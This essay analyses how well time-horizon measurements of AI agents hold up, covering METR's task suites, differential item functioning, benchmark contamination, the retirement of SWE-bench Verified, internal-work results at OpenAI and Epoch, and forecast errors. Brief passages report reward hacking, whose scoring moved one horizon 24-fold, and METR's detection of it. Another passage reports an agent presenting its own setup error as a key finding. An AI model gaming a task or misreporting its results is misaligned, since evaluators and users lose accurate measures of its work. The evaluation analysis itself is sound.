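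The researcher put GPT-5.4 into the working environment of each HCAST and RE-Bench task, with the same tools that an agent would have, and asked it to rate the task on each property, mostly with a yes or no. The properties included whether an agent could check its exact score as often as it liked, whether it could recover from mistakes, and whether a team of people would finish much faster than one person. The researcher then calculated how far agents' success rates differed from METR's fitted curves. If a curve predicted 60% success and the agent managed 90%, the task was 30 points easier than its length suggested. The researcher averaged these gaps over two Anthropic models (Opus 4.5 and 4.6) and two OpenAI models (GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex), then checked whether the averages correlated with GPT-5.4's ratings.

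The properties mostly did not have the expected effects. The researcher had named three combinations of properties in advance as the most promising, including one for tasks that are easy to check and need no new ideas. All three had small effects with wide confidence intervals, and one effect was the opposite of what was expected. In the wider set, the only property with a significant effect in the expected direction was whether an agent could solve the task by combining approaches it already knew. That effect was barely significant, and only on one of three statistical measures.

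The null result is weak evidence against the theories. All of METR's tasks have automatic scoring and most involve software, so they vary much less in these ways than real work does. Yes-or-no ratings discard detail, and errors in the human times add noise to the gaps. METR also scores a cheating run as a failure, which makes a task look hard even if the agent could have solved it honestly. The researcher still believes it matters whether a task resembles training data and whether an agent can improve its answer in small steps.

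The study measured whether agents as a group differ from people, so it also could not find DIF between developers. A property that helped one company's pair of models and hurt the other's would have canceled out in the average.

Simple labels explain little about task difficulty on other benchmarks too. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, used 166 public runs to estimate how hard each issue was for AI and found that the project an issue came from accounted for only 7% of the variation in difficulty.

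### Outside software, length can matter much less

In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025), METR applied its method to nine other benchmarks. It left out any benchmark on which task length predicted success too weakly, meaning that more than half of the models had a slope below 0.25 per doubling. At that slope, doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by only 1.28. The average slope on METR's own suite was about 0.6.

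Questions about videos did not meet the minimum. On the benchmark Video-MME, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly for videos under two minutes and 67% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that trend would give the model a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes of video, which means little. To test whether long stretches of irrelevant footage explained the weak trend, METR ran GPT-4o-mini on 3,000 questions from CG-Bench, which marks the relevant segments. Each doubling of the relevant footage lowered the success rate by about 0.9 percentage points, and the interval included zero.

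Nguyen and Fithian cite this as a case where human time predicts success poorly, but METR had no human times for these questions. It used the length of the video instead, and a person who can skip through an hour-long video may need only a few minutes to answer. The case is therefore evidence about video length as a substitute for human time. Pay is also a doubtful substitute, since the success of OpenAI's o1 on SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance programming jobs, had no significant relation to what the job paid.

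Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, found that the time a task takes a person mattered surprisingly little to whether language models succeeded at it. They wrote concrete examples of more than 6,000 text-based tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations. Workers with experience of the job estimated how long each example would take a person and rated answers from 41 models. An answer counted as a success if a manager would accept it without edits.

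In Mertens and colleagues' data, the models succeeded 60% of the time, and a tenfold increase in task length lowered the log-odds of success by 0.27, which would take that rate down to 53%. On METR's data, they calculated a drop of 1.08, which would take it down to 34%. The drop in their own data is about 0.08 per doubling of task length, a third of METR's minimum. The drop also varied by occupation, from 0.29 per tenfold increase in computing and mathematics jobs to a level indistinguishable from zero in about half of the job families, including legal work and most healthcare.

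Mertens and colleagues checked several explanations for why their curve is flatter than METR's. Leaving out METR's shortest tasks hardly changed METR's slope. Separate curves for each model were generally no steeper than the combined one. Errors in the workers' time estimates would flatten the curve, but the estimates would typically have to be off by a factor of 5.5 to account for the whole difference. Mertens and colleagues think the difference more likely comes from the kind of task, since their tasks often have no single right answer.

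The format probably contributed as well. Every prompt had to contain all the information needed, and the models had to answer in at most 700 words. Workers estimated that the computing and mathematics tasks took people 20 hours on average. Much of that time may go into finding information and trying things out. METR's agents have to do this, but a model answering a complete written prompt doesn't, so the study is better evidence about written answers than about agents.

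A slope this flat also makes doubling times misleading. Horizons in the study doubled every 2.7 months, a shorter doubling time than METR's, but the success rate rose by only about eight to ten percentage points a year. On a suite with GPT-5's slope, the same yearly gain in log-odds would double the horizon about every 19 months. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to report the change in success rates.

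None of this is DIF in itself. If a short task is hard for every agent, human time predicts its difficulty badly, but the task can still be used to rank agents fairly. Nguyen and Fithian point out that a single difficulty per task can be useful even where human time predicts it poorly. DIF is the more serious problem for comparing agents, because with DIF no single difficulty is right for all of them.

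### How a task becomes easier or harder over time

Item drift is differential item functioning (DIF) between agents from different dates instead of different developers. Suppose one generation of agents passes 27% of runs on a set of tasks and the next passes 50%, a gain of one logit. If the success rate on one public task rises from 27% to 88%, a gain of three logits, the extra two logits are drift. If success falls with task length at the rate it does for GPT-5, that much drift would make a task that takes people 16 hours as easy for agents as an ordinary task of about 1.4 hours.

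Testers can put the date into the logistic regression in place of the developer, but few old and new models have equal ability to compare, because newer models are usually more capable. The best pairs match a small recent model with a flagship from a year or two earlier that performs about as well. If a small model from 2026 matches a 2024 flagship overall but does far better on a few public tasks, those tasks have probably drifted.

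Several things can cause drift:

- *Public task descriptions.* The paper on HCAST describes every task and gives its estimated length. A developer cannot copy a solution from a description, but can build similar exercises or hire a company to write them.
- *Leaked solutions.* A model that has seen the answer may only need to remember it. The task's difficulty then depends on which models saw the solution, so drift and DIF occur together.
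- *Training on similar tasks.* This lowers the difficulty of a whole type of task at once. Benchmark tasks are especially exposed because, as METR notes, they are nearly always cheap to run and score, which makes them convenient for reinforcement learning.
- *Changed software.* Some of METR's tasks rely on outside websites, which can change after people have been timed on them. The program that runs the agent matters too.
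- *Reward hacking.* An agent that finds a loophole passes without doing the work. The task then measures whether an agent notices the loophole and uses it.

In 35 runs from Bulut's study, the same models appeared with several agent programs and the same programs with several models. The model accounted for 81% of the variation in ability, the program for 14%, and the particular combination for 5%. These shares are imprecise, but tests on Terminal-Bench 2.0 gave similar ones. The combination can still matter a lot in individual cases. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got its best result, 53%, with the consulting company EPAM's program, but GPT-4o scored only 26% with that program, compared with 38 to 39% with two others.

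Reward hacking has had the largest documented effect on a time horizon estimate. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol changed by a factor of 24 depending on how cheating runs were scored. Counting a cheating run as a success credits the agent with work it did not do, and counting it as a failure assumes the agent could not have done that work, so neither method restores the task's original difficulty.

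### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, and it became a standard measure of coding ability. The best score later rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks. In February 2026, in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, the company withdrew its support for the benchmark, calling it increasingly contaminated, and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

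OpenAI audited the 27.6% of the benchmark's tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4% of these had tests that rejected working solutions. That is about 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16%, so an agent that fixed every issue correctly might score only 84%. The best models were already within about three points of that score. In Bulut's data, which run to September 2026, the best public submission scored 79.2%, and all 166 runs had failed the same 27 tasks.

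OpenAI's other objection was that models could have trained on the solutions, since the issues and their fixes come from public projects and models learn from public code. The two problems make each other worse. If a test accepts only a detail that the issue never mentions, such as a particular function name, an agent working only from the issue will usually fail, but one that remembers the original fix can pass. As agents solve the ordinary tasks, tasks like this determine which agent leads, and a higher score may reflect better memory of the fixes.

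Scores near the top of the benchmark therefore lost much of their meaning, but scores from 2024 did not. Most agents at that time failed half of the tasks, so faults in 16% of the tasks lowered everyone's score without changing the ranking much. A benchmark can become useless as agents improve, even if its tasks stay the same.

### Private tasks, re-scoring and fresh tasks

Keeping tasks private is the main defence against leaks. METR keeps most of TH1.1 private and runs those tasks only through providers that agree not to store the data. This protects the answers but does not prevent training on similar tasks. Outside researchers also cannot inspect private tasks for faults like those OpenAI found.

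To detect reward hacking, METR searches the runs for suspicious behaviour using language models, keywords and manual checks. Several people then review the flagged runs and decide on any new score. Result files also need checking. Bulut excluded one SWE-bench submission that had a reported score of 69.6% but a result file marking every task as failed. In a DIF analysis, that file would have made hundreds of tasks look impossibly hard for one capable model.

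METR retired 15 faulty or leaked tasks in January 2026. Retiring such tasks can bias a benchmark, depending on which tasks testers choose to examine. If they examine only tasks that agents find surprisingly easy, they will remove some that are easy by chance and keep those that are hard by chance, and every horizon will fall. OpenAI's audit instead focused on tasks that models often failed. A fairer procedure applies the same check to tasks that are easier or harder than expected, and removes a task only for an identifiable fault.

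Leaked tasks inflate the ability scores that testers use to match agents, which hides some of the drift in difficulty. Testers can remove the flagged tasks, recalculate ability and test again. Zwick found that this refinement improves detection when the differences in difficulty mostly favor the same group, but can reduce it when they balance out. Leaks only make tasks easier, so refinement should help here.

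Testing agents on newly written tasks of the same type and length as the originals is more informative than any of these statistics. An agent will do worse on the new tasks if it has memorized solutions to the old ones, but not if it has learned the skill.

Comparing public and private tasks is most informative when the designer plans it from the start. Suppose someone writes 100 tasks, publishes a random 50 and keeps the rest private. Two years later, an agent passes 40 of the public tasks and 30 of the private ones. Because the public tasks were chosen at random, the gap of 20 percentage points estimates the effect of publication, with a 95% interval of about 2 to 38 points. METR's public tasks were not a random selection, since they include all of RE-Bench. Opus 4.6's horizon drops when the public tasks are removed, but this could be because the model had seen solutions or because it is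 good at that kind of research problem.

### A measurement fault or a real difference in skill

Briggs calls DIF a necessary but not sufficient condition for bias, because the second ability that a question draws on may be part of what the test should measure. DIF statistics can show that one developer's agents find contest tasks easier, but people have to decide whether that advantage should count.

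The answer depends on the claim being made. A government that wants to know whether a model could help attackers should measure the model's skill at breaking into programs, and that skill is equally dangerous whether or not it came from targeted training. But if a company uses the horizon to predict how well a model will maintain its accounting software, the same skill lengthens the horizon without making the model more useful. The contest tasks are sound in both cases, but a single horizon suits only the first claim, and only if enough of the tasks are about hacking. A separate horizon for each subject would serve both users better, although TH1.1 has too few long tasks to estimate these horizons precisely.

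Memorized solutions and loopholes are easier to judge, because hardly anyone wants to know whether an agent remembers the fix for a bug that a project corrected years ago. Training on similar tasks is an intermediate case, to be judged by how far the improvement carries over to other work. The improvement is real if practice on contest problems also helps an agent find flaws in ordinary company software, but the benchmark overstates the skill if the gain disappears when the task has a different layout or an unfamiliar tool.

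DIF methods match test takers by their performance on the test itself, so they can find a few uneven questions among many sound ones but cannot detect a fault that affects all questions equally. This limitation matters more for AI than for schools. If every developer trains heavily on tidy, automatically scored programming tasks, all of METR's tasks become easier together, so no task stands out and the whole change looks like a rise in ability. METR expects benchmark tasks to be easier for models than real work in the same field, but it does not know whether the gap is constant or growing. Only results from outside the suite can show which, and this is one reason METR later became interested in tasks that take people weeks or that need human judgment to score.

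## Tasks of up to 200 hours, compared with work inside AI companies

On 20 November 2026, METR published its first results with TH2, which adds far longer tasks than TH1.1 had. METR estimates that the longest would take a person 200 hours, or five working weeks. Two days earlier, OpenAI had reported how often AI agents succeed at work its own researchers give them. The two results look hard to reconcile. The best agents can do METR tasks that would take a person about a week, but agents working alone inside OpenAI fail more than half of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

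### Three timed tasks

Only three of the tasks that Kinniment and colleagues added have formal human baselines, so nearly all the human times for the suite's longest tasks are estimates. One attempt at the longest task would cost at least $10,000 at METR's rates.

Three timed tasks give little evidence of whether the estimates as a group are too long or too short. On its older tasks, METR found that 80% of researchers' estimates fell within a factor of four of the measured time. If the errors on the new tasks are as large, they have a standard deviation of about 1.56 doublings. The average error across three tasks then has a standard error of 0.9 doublings, so its 95% interval extends a factor of 3.4 in either direction. If the estimates were three times too long on average, three timed tasks could easily fail to show it. Detecting a shared error of 50% would take about 28 timed tasks.

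If an agent's measured horizon is 40 hours, a shared error of a factor of 3.4 means the true horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 136 hours. ErnestScribbler considered a smaller systematic error, a factor of 2.3, which would give a range of 17 to 92 hours. Such an error would not change how the agents rank, because they all attempt the same tasks.

### A horizon of about a work week

*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. If that means a 50% success rate, METR's usual threshold, the horizon is about 40 hours. The 80% horizon would be about seven hours with GPT-5's slope and about four with the shallower slope of Claude Opus 4.6.

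TH1.1 could not have measured a 40-hour horizon, because its longest tasks take 30 hours. An agent with that horizon and GPT-5's slope would pass 56% of those tasks, so the fitted curve would cross 50% beyond all the data. The same agent would pass only about 21% of 200-hour tasks, so TH2 again contains tasks that the best agents usually fail. Going from 30 to 200 hours adds 2.7 doublings of task length, which would keep the suite useful for about ten more months if horizons keep growing at the rate in the update.

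Kinniment and colleagues estimate that the doubling time is 3.6 months, with a 95% interval of 2.1 to 4.9 months. The table compares this with the estimates METR published in January, converted from days to months.

| Estimate | Doubling time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| TH1.0, since 2023 | 5.4 months | 4.2 to 6.9 months |
| TH1.1, since 2023 | 4.3 months | 3.5 to 5.3 months |
| TH1.1, since 2024 | 2.9 months | |
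| November 2026 update | 3.6 months | 2.1 to 4.9 months |

The new figure lies between the two TH1.1 estimates, and its interval includes both, so it gives no sign that progress slowed once agents faced harder tasks. A slowdown might have appeared if the high horizons of early 2026 had mostly been an artifact of a suite with too few long tasks. The new figure is not evidence of a speed-up either, because the difference between 4.3 and 3.6 months is smaller than the change METR produced in January by revising its task set.

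The interval is also wide. A doubling time of 3.6 months means horizons grow tenfold in a year, but the ends of the interval correspond to 5.5-fold and 52-fold growth. Adding longer tasks made it possible to estimate the strongest agents' horizons, but the growth rate is still poorly known.

### Costlier tasks

Agents did worse on more expensive tasks than on cheaper ones of the same length. This may be because developers train agents mostly on tasks that are cheap to run. If so, agents have improved most on cheap tasks, which are the kind that benchmarks contain.

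The result means a horizon depends on the mix of cheap and costly tasks in the suite. If costly tasks were one logit harder than cheap tasks of equal length, then with GPT-5's slope they would be as hard as cheap tasks 3.4 times as long. An agent with a 40-hour horizon on cheap tasks would then have a 12-hour horizon on costly ones, and a horizon of about 22 hours on a suite with equal numbers of both. A statistician could add a cost term to an item response model and report separate horizons for cheap and costly work.

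### Tasks that need judgment

Kinniment and colleagues also found that agents have weaker judgment where feedback is slow or unclear. Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article gives the likely reason. Reinforcement learning has driven much of the progress in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. It is harder to apply to a decision such as which research direction to pursue, because it may take months to find out whether the choice was good.

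METR tested judgment with tasks related to automating AI research. In one, agents designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

The evaluation-design result is not entirely clear. According to the same summary, METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on these tasks, compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. But Faisal writes that no model cleared the bar on judgment-heavy work. Both statements can be true if a design can reach the bar without being useful to METR, or if "borderline" means that the judges disagreed. Either way, models seem to have improved at evaluation design within a year, though they still produce no designs that METR's staff would use.

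If an agent produces no useful designs, how strongly that counts against it depends on how often people produce useful ones. Suppose METR's staff would find one in five of a competent colleague's designs useful. An equally good agent would then have an 11% chance of producing no useful designs in ten attempts. If four in five of the colleague's designs were useful, ten failures would be overwhelming evidence that the agent was worse.

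Human scoring also adds a problem that METR's automatically scored tasks don't have. Examination boards know it from marking essays, where a candidate's grade depends partly on who reads the paper. They can extend the Rasch model with a term for the marker:

logit p = θ − b − s

Here θ is ability, b is the difficulty of the task and s is the strictness of the judge. If a judge becomes one logit more lenient over a year, the chance that they accept a design of unchanged quality rises from 27% to 50%. METR's staff could become more lenient as they get used to the style of AI-written designs, or stricter as they expect more from new models. Exam boards guard against such changes by mixing old scripts into a new batch without telling the markers. The same method would work here if last year's designs were mixed with those of Opus 5.5.

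Researchers cannot calculate a time horizon or a doubling time from such ratings, because "borderline above" and "clearly below" only give an order. Matt Putz of METR expects that trends on tasks that are hard to verify will remain difficult to establish. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor nevertheless called the more creative evaluations a welcome change, and said he was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended work.

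### What OpenAI's researchers delegate

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, covers real requests from employees instead of a fixed task suite. For research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share that agents completed without help rose from 23% in March to 46% in October.

When an agent does real work, nobody times a person doing the same job, so the figure of two to four hours has to be an estimate. A person or program also has to judge afterwards whether the agent succeeded and whether it did so without help. A researcher who steps in early to save time may turn what would have been an unaided success into an aided one.

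Success rates vary widely around this average, depending on the kind of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model). This gap is 2.4 logits. If the two kinds of task take people equally long, and success falls with task length as it does for GPT-5, the coding tasks are as hard for agents as checks that take people 20 times as long.

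With differences that large, a change in which tasks researchers delegate can move the average as much as a better agent can. The table shows a hypothetical company where agents do routine and difficult tasks, all two to four hours long. Each row after the first shows a different way the average could rise from 23% to 46%.

| | Routine share of tasks | Success on routine tasks | Success on difficult tasks | Overall |
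|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 26% | 60% | 10% | 23% |
| October, same agent, more routine work | 72% | 60% | 10% | 46% |
| October, better agent, same work | 26% | 86% | 32% | 46% |
| October, much better agent, harder work | 10% | 90% | 41% | 46% |

In the second row, researchers have learned what the agent is good at, but the agent itself has not improved. In the last row, it has improved by about 1.8 logits, but part of that gain doesn't show because the work is harder.

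*Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI's earlier report of 6 September with the same main title, says that the company's researchers are giving agents increasingly complex tasks and that the agents succeed at them more often. If tasks of a given length also became harder, the rise to 46% understates how much the agents improved. But the more complex tasks may just be longer, which would move them out of the two-to-four-hour band without making the tasks within it any harder.

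OpenAI could give the October agent a sample of the requests from March, with the files as they were then, to serve the same purpose as questions shared between two exams. It would take less work to calculate October's success rate for each kind of work and then average those rates, weighting each by that kind of work's share of requests in March. That would correct for a shift from coding to monitoring, but not for a shift toward harder coding tasks.

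Taken at face value, the rise from 23% to 46% in seven months is about as fast as METR's trend, in which the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. The rise is a gain of 1.05 logits. With GPT-5's slope, that equals 1.9 doublings of the horizon, or one every 3.8 months. With the shallower slope of Opus 4.6, the horizon would have doubled every 2.7 months. The agreement with METR's trend could be a coincidence, given how much the mix of tasks may have changed, but the figures aren't evidence that progress on real work has been much slower than on benchmarks.

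The September report also announced that OpenAI had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This seems inconsistent with a success rate below one half on tasks of a few hours, but different conditions may explain it. An agent that gets corrected along the way can complete much longer work than one that gets a single request and no help, and well-defined tasks are only part of what researchers delegate.

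### Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI tested agents on its staff's regular work and applied the standard it expects from employees. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met that standard, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's own index.

An October round used the same approach. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes tasks in five categories, including graphic design and planning research projects. The agents had to gather context and use tools, as an employee would. Staff scored each result against a rubric listing what they would check in a colleague's work. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to an agent. The top scorers, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

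Hong and colleagues warn that a rubric score of 65% doesn't mean models are two thirds of the way to automation. The rubric items that models miss may be the hard ones. For example, models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run. A manager would also reject or send back every one of these results. METR's scoring would count them all as failures, so the 65% can't be compared with the 50% success rate that defines a horizon.

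One failure shows how this work differs from a typical benchmark task. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token budget, the amount of text they may produce, too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. GPT-6 Astra then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. No test failed and no program crashed, so noticing the mistake required questioning a result that looked interesting.

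According to The Information, GPT-6 Astra is also one of the models that can finish a work week's worth of METR's tasks. The contrast must therefore come from the tasks, the scoring or the human times, rather than from comparing a strong model with a weak one.

Epoch's test also has a selection effect. Hong and colleagues removed one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing solved tasks keeps a benchmark difficult, but "no model met the standard" can then stay true while agents take over more of the work. If a company starts with 20 tasks and drops each one once agents can do it, the score on the last five may still be zero after 15 have been dropped. The number of tasks staff have handed over is then a better measure of progress than the score.

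The chart task is a single case, and the October results otherwise fit METR's findings. Models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that required judgment or picking up a style from examples. Given many examples of Epoch's graphics, Fable 5.1 produced a chart cluttered with too much information, while a staff designer made a clean, simple one.

### Naam's ratios

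In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues that METR's chart and the forecasts built on it badly misjudge what AI can do in practice. He compares 80% time horizons on real work with those on benchmarks. The real-work horizons are based on data from inside OpenAI and from Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon. He reconstructs the benchmark horizons from models' scores on Epoch's index, because METR had not measured the models directly. He also includes AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress.

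| Source of the 80% horizon | Multiple of OpenAI's internal horizon | Multiple of Google's internal horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction for the same models | 33 | 41 |
| Reconstruction for the frontier on 1 September (26.7 hours) | 133 | 177 |
| Original AI 2027 scenario | 111 | 114 |

Dividing 26.7 hours by 133 and 177 gives internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. So on work inside these companies, agents are 80% reliable only at tasks that take a person about ten minutes or less.

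The ratios of 33 and 41 are the fairer ones. If the internal horizons are the same in both rows, the reconstruction for matching models gives an 80% horizon of six to seven hours, about a quarter of the 26.7 hours for the frontier. The increase from 33 to 133 would then come from comparing OpenAI's agents with a stronger model, not from how messy real work is.

One of three objections Naam addresses in an addendum is that Epoch's index may not be the ideal measure. Predictions of METR horizons from such an index have often been off by 30 or 40% and sometimes by a factor of two, and reconstructing a horizon of many hours requires extrapolating beyond most of the data. The work week that The Information reported for GPT-6 Astra provides a rough check, though. It implies an 80% horizon of four to seven hours, close to the reconstruction for matching models. Errors in the conversion could plausibly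 account for a factor of two out of the 33.

Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Naam uses little or no Anthropic data, because the company has published less about its internal work. METR did see some internal evidence, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of what the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping other developers, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Naam calls the redactions irresponsible. Whatever the redacted evidence contains, a lead for Anthropic would mainly affect the ratios of 133 and 177. It couldn't explain why the same OpenAI or Google models do so much better on benchmarks than on internal work.

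The remaining objection is that METR tries to remove tasks that nobody could pass, while researchers at a company ask for things that turn out to be infeasible or are described too poorly for anyone to do. Like broken benchmark tasks, these requests shorten the measured horizon most at high success thresholds. If an agent had an 80% horizon of 6.6 hours on sound tasks and GPT-5's slope, it would pass 98.6% of 12-minute tasks. If 19% of all requests were impossible, its success rate at 12 minutes would fall to 80%, so its 80% horizon would be 12 minutes, or 33 times shorter. Impossible requests alone could therefore produce Naam's entire ratio for OpenAI.

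OpenAI's own figures rule out impossible requests as the only explanation. On tasks of around three hours, the same agent would pass 89% of the feasible tasks. With 19% of all tasks impossible, it would pass 72% overall, but OpenAI reported 46%. Using Opus 4.6's shallower slope also gives 72%. Impossible requests may still contribute, but something must also make the feasible tasks harder than benchmark tasks of the same length.

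### A wrong scale or different tasks

That something could be the unit of measurement. If METR's human times are long compared with those that AI companies use, agents would have a shorter horizon at the companies even on identical work. The alternative is that the companies' tasks really are harder for agents than METR's tasks of equal length. Both possibilities fit into METR's formula:

logit p = β (h − log₂ t − log₂ c) − d

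Here h is the agent's log₂ horizon on the benchmark, t is the company's estimate of a task's length, c is the number of METR minutes that correspond to one company minute, and d is the extra difficulty of real work in logits. The values of c and d affect an agent's average success rate only through the sum β log₂ c + d. With GPT-5's slope, a ratio of 33 requires that sum to be 2.85. A c of 33 and a d of zero would produce the same success rates as a c of one and a d of 2.85, so one can't tell from Naam's ratios which is responsible.

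Other evidence suggests that the scale matters a lot. METR times skilled newcomers to the code, and in its small comparison, the engineers who maintained the code were 5 to 18 times faster. If OpenAI's "two to four hours" is how long its own researchers would need, METR's baseliners might need days for the same task. A c of 5 would reduce the ratio from 33 to 6.6, and a c of 18 would reduce it to 1.8. OpenAI's estimates may not assume that much familiarity with the code, but insiders' and newcomers' times are still not directly comparable.

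After this adjustment, a gap of roughly 0.5 to 1.5 logits remains, which differences between the tasks could easily explain. Within OpenAI, the difference between checking training runs and writing inference code was 2.4 logits. METR's agents did worse on costlier tasks of the same length, and Epoch's did worse on open-ended ones. Naam thinks benchmark designers favour clear-cut tasks because a program has to be able to score them, and he credits METR with understanding the gap and working on it. If he is right, METR's chart can be accurate for its own tasks and still be a poor guide to how much of a researcher's day an agent can take over, but this is a weaker claim than the one in his title.

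Growth rates over time could help separate the explanations. A fixed error in the scale doesn't change the doubling time, so it can't make the gap between benchmarks and real work grow. Naam finds that the gap did grow, with OpenAI's internal 80% horizon rising much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. If so, the tasks must have changed, or agents must have improved less on real work than on benchmarks. But OpenAI's success rates on tasks of two to four hours rose about as fast as METR's trend implies, which suggests that the gap didn't grow. Both results could be true if agents got better at long tasks while still failing a persistent share of short ones. Changes in what researchers delegate could also have produced either result.

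A direct test would use the same tasks on both scales. OpenAI could pick a few dozen real requests at random, before any agent has attempted them, and have its own researchers estimate the times. METR could pay newcomers to do the same work under its usual conditions. The ratio of the two sets of times would give c. Running one agent on both these requests and METR's tasks, with the same people judging success on both, would give d. Each request would take an insider two to four hours and a newcomer perhaps several days, so timing someone on it would cost far less than timing someone on a 200-hour task.

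## What measurement errors do to doubling times and forecasts

Forecasts of what AI agents will be able to do in a year or two usually extend a single line. METR takes the models that set a record when they came out, plots the base-2 logarithm of each horizon against the release date, and fits a straight line by least squares. If x is a model's release date in months and y its log₂ horizon, with averages x̄ and ȳ, then

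slope = Σ (x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ (x − x̄)²

doubling time = 1 / slope

The further a model's release date is from the middle of the period, the more the model affects the slope of the trend line. If METR overestimates the horizon of a model released in the middle, the line moves up a little but keeps its slope. The same mistake for the newest model makes the line steeper. METR's estimates are least reliable for the newest models.

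### From seven months to under four

Kwa and colleagues first estimated a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to early 2025. By August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put it at about 135 days in 2025, 185 days in 2024 and 210 days historically. In January 2026, METR published estimates for three periods and two task suites.

| Models released | Doubling time on TH1.0 | Doubling time on TH1.1 |
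|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days, with TH1.0 horizons for the three oldest models |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The doubling time falls from 196 to 89 days when the trend line starts in 2024 instead of 2019 and the suite changes from TH1.0 to TH1.1. The later start shortens it by 44% with TH1.0, and switching to TH1.1 shortens it by another 19%. On a log scale, the later start accounts for about three quarters of the fall and the new suite for a quarter. For a line that starts in 2023, the suite has a larger effect than the start date. The November 2026 estimate of the doubling time was 3.6 months.

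A later start date makes sense if the pace of progress really changed around then, but it leaves fewer models to fit. Halving both the number of models and the period they cover makes the standard error of the slope 2.8 times as large. METR's first suggestion of a speed-up in 2024 was based on only six models, according to *METR Time Horizons*.

Greenblatt's doubling times for the single years, 185 and 135 days, also fit badly with METR's figure for the two years together, 109 days, which is shorter than either. Later models and different ways of fitting the trend line may explain some of the gap, but so could a jump in horizons between the two years. Suppose horizons double every six months, a new model comes out every four months, and horizons also jump fourfold once, between the third and fourth of six models. A single line fitted through all six gives a doubling time of 3.4 months, even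 though horizons doubled every six months both before and after the jump.

Epoch AI found such a jump when reasoning models arrived in 2024, and a trend two to three times as fast among reasoning models. So the pace probably did change, but a trend line that starts in early 2024 mixes that change with a jump that may not happen again.

### Errors that tilt the line

The table shows how different errors affect the results for the same five invented models, which are released four months apart and have true horizons of 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 hours.

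| What goes wrong | Recorded horizons (hours) | Fitted doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 | 4 months |
| Every horizon is twice too long | 8, 16, 32, 64, 128 | 4 months |
| The overstatement grows with length | 4, 9.5, 23, 54, 128 | 3.2 months |
| The suite cannot register more than 16 hours | 4, 8, 16, 16, 16 | 8 months |
| The newest horizon is four times too long | 4, 8, 16, 32, 256 | 2.9 months |
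| The last two models measured are half as capable as the frontier | 4, 8, 16, 16, 32 | 5.7 months |

With the ceiling at 16 hours, the log₂ values of the measured horizons are 2, 3, 4, 4 and 4. The models' release dates are −8, −4, 0, 4 and 8 months from the middle release. Multiplying each log₂ value by its date and adding the products gives 20, and the squared dates add up to 160. The slope is therefore 20/160 doublings per month, or one doubling every eight months, although the true horizons doubled every four months.

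Entering "at least 16 hours" as exactly 16 has the same effect. Leaving such models out works in this example because the measurements contain no noise. In real data, a model near the ceiling stays in if noise lowers its measured horizon to 14 hours but drops out if noise raises it to 20, so the remaining models make growth look too slow. Censored regression keeps these models in the data by entering their horizons as "16 or more".

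An overestimated last point has the opposite effect. Suppose the last model's horizon is estimated at 256 hours, four times its true value. An error that large is plausible, since the upper end of Claude Opus 4.6's interval was 5.5 times its estimated horizon. The line fitted to 4, 8, 16, 32 and 256 hours still accounts for 92% of the variation, so the fit looks good on a chart. A year after the last release, the true trend reaches 512 hours, while the line flattened by the ceiling predicts 60 hours and the line with the overestimated point predicts 2,700.

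The overestimated point also makes steady growth look like acceleration. A quadratic curve fitted to the same five log horizons gives a doubling time of 16 months at the start and 1.6 months at the end.

Errors in the human times have barely affected the doubling time so far, but an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor still moves the date at which agents reach a given horizon:

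delay = doubling time × log₂(factor)

If horizons double every 3.6 months, ErnestScribbler's 2.3-fold systematic error shifts a forecast by a little over four months in either direction. Naam's 33-fold gap between benchmark and internal horizons would shift it by 18 months if the gap stayed constant. If the gap is growing, as Naam argues, horizons on real work are also growing more slowly than benchmark horizons, and the delay increases over time.

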